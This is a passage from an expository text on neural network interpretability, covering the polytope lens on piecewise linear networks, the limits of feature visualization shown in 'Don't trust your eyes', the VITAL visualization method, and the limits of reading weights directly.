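Even a cluster that passes these controls describes only the state of a layer, which earlier layers may compute in different ways. An image with only a wheel and an image with only grass both produce an output of 1 in networks A and B, but through different hidden units in A and the same hidden unit in B. Clustering the outputs would put the two images together in both networks.

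We can track an input's route through the network by recording which units are on, meaning that their activation is above zero. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network applies a single linear formula with a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

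For an image with only a wheel, network A has its first unit on and its second off, and computes $w - g$. For an image with only grass, it has its first unit off and its second on, and computes $g - w$. Network B has its first unit on and its second off for both images, and computes $w + g$ each time. Grouping images by these patterns therefore separates the two formulas in A and correctly shows only one in B.

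*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes these regions as a basis for describing how networks compute. There are far too many to list, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of units. The paper instead gives each region a code, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and compares regions by counting the positions where their codes match. Regions with similar codes usually apply similar formulas.

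They tested several predictions on InceptionV1. They took activation vectors from one branch of layer 4c, at one position per image, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. Most clusters had one recognizable meaning, such as a particular type of animal. In the language model GPT-2 small, clustering the on-and-off codes also grouped inputs with similar meanings, even though these codes record only whether each unit is active.

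These clusters are weak evidence for the polytope view in particular, because any account in which a layer represents similar images similarly would predict them. The researchers also found that directions from non-negative matrix factorization mostly had a single meaning, so the regions had no clear advantage over them.

A more specific prediction was that networks place more boundaries between images of different classes. To measure the density of boundaries between two images, Black and colleagues counted the units whose state differed and divided by the distance between the activation vectors. In the trained network, this density was slightly lower for two images of the same class than for two of different classes, and the difference grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show the same pattern, so training probably caused the difference.

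Another prediction was only partly correct. Multiplying an activation vector by a large enough number changes the predicted class, and the researchers expected this to happen where boundaries are dense. But boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the original vector, and many class changes happened far beyond that vector, where there were few boundaries.

The polytope view gives an exact formula for any one image, which a cluster of activations does not. But the formula has a coefficient for every pixel, and another image may need a different formula. The codes in these experiments covered only the clustered layer and those after it, so they describe how the network processes a state but not how it reached that state, which would require codes for the earlier layers. Black and colleagues say they are not sure the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that it does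 not yet divide a computation into features that people can understand separately.

### Images optimized to excite a unit

Feature visualization, which produces images that excite a unit, helped Heimersheim and Hobbhahn find the 1 in the digit classifier. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images can be unrelated to how a network processes photographs. They altered networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, while accuracy on ordinary photographs changed little or not at all. Someone who receives a network from another party therefore can't rely on such images to check it.

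Most networks have not been altered this way, so a second experiment, on an ordinary InceptionV1, matters more. The researchers made visualizations for the network's output units, whose correct meanings are known. They fed these images back into the network and compared the activations with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, a "cat" visualization was about as similar in its activations to cat photographs as photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

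Some difference between visualizations and photographs is expected, because a visualization leaves out the usual background and exaggerates what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the two could differ in simple features such as lines and textures, but they object that the difference continues into layers that are supposed to represent parts of objects.

They also proved that one can infer little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from where its activation is highest and lowest. For example, two units could have activations $x$ and $x^{10}$, where $x$ measures how clearly an image shows a wheel, from 0 to 1. Both activations are lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$, so a perfect visualization would be the same for both units. But for an image with $x = 0.8$, the first unit has an activation of 0.8 and the second 0.11. Without further knowledge of the unit, nobody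 can tell from the visualization whether a new image will activate it strongly or hardly at all.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that visualizations are usually misleading. For the digit classifier, they suggested an explanation that later passed several independent tests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using visualizations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as real images.

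In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to improve the images themselves. Their method collects real images that strongly activate the unit, then adjusts a new image until each channel in the chosen layers has a distribution of activations similar to theirs, rather than pushing an activation as high as possible. This discourages patterns from repeating too often, because the repetition would produce too many high values. For hidden units, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit, which reduces the influence of incidental features such as grass around a bird's beak.

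The resulting images were easier to recognize than those from older methods, although complex spatial arrangements remained difficult. They would probably also do better on the comparison with photographs, but partly because the method makes their activations resemble those of real images. A more recognizable image can still misrepresent the unit if the reference images are misleading. It would be useful to test whether seeing these images helps people predict a unit's response to new photographs.

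### Limits of reading weights

Reading the weights alone is not enough, because rescaling changes them too. Dividing the grass channel by 3 changed its class weight from −1 to −3 without changing its effect, so the size of a weight means little until we know how large the activations are.

The weights also include connections that may never matter. If grass and coral never appear in the same photograph, a weight that lets one cancel the other has no effect on any real prediction. A connection through a ReLU has an effect only while that unit is on, and Black and colleagues note that it is hard to know which units will be on without running the network.

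In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) encountered similar problems in language models. They used weights to find which words activate a feature, but struggled to separate meaningful connections from noise, and some strong connections did not hold in every context. They therefore kept only connections with unusually large weights and ran the model to check that the suggested words activated the feature. For context-dependent features, they traced which inputs caused each activation and clustered the examples by cause, much as PURE does for image classifiers.

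It is also difficult to choose which parts to divide a network into. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into single units, filters or layers, even though the weights connect these parts. A better division might use directions or groups of units, but researchers usually find those by analysing activations, and many different sets of concepts can describe the same activations equally well.

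Even after dividing a network into suitable parts, a person needs the right hypothesis about what it computes. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. People would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, so someone looking for carrying in the weights would not have found it. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

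The hand-written curve detectors for InceptionV1 are still a strong argument for reading weights. Black and colleagues report that the network lost little of its performance when researchers replaced the original detectors with these. That test required running the whole network and recording its outputs.
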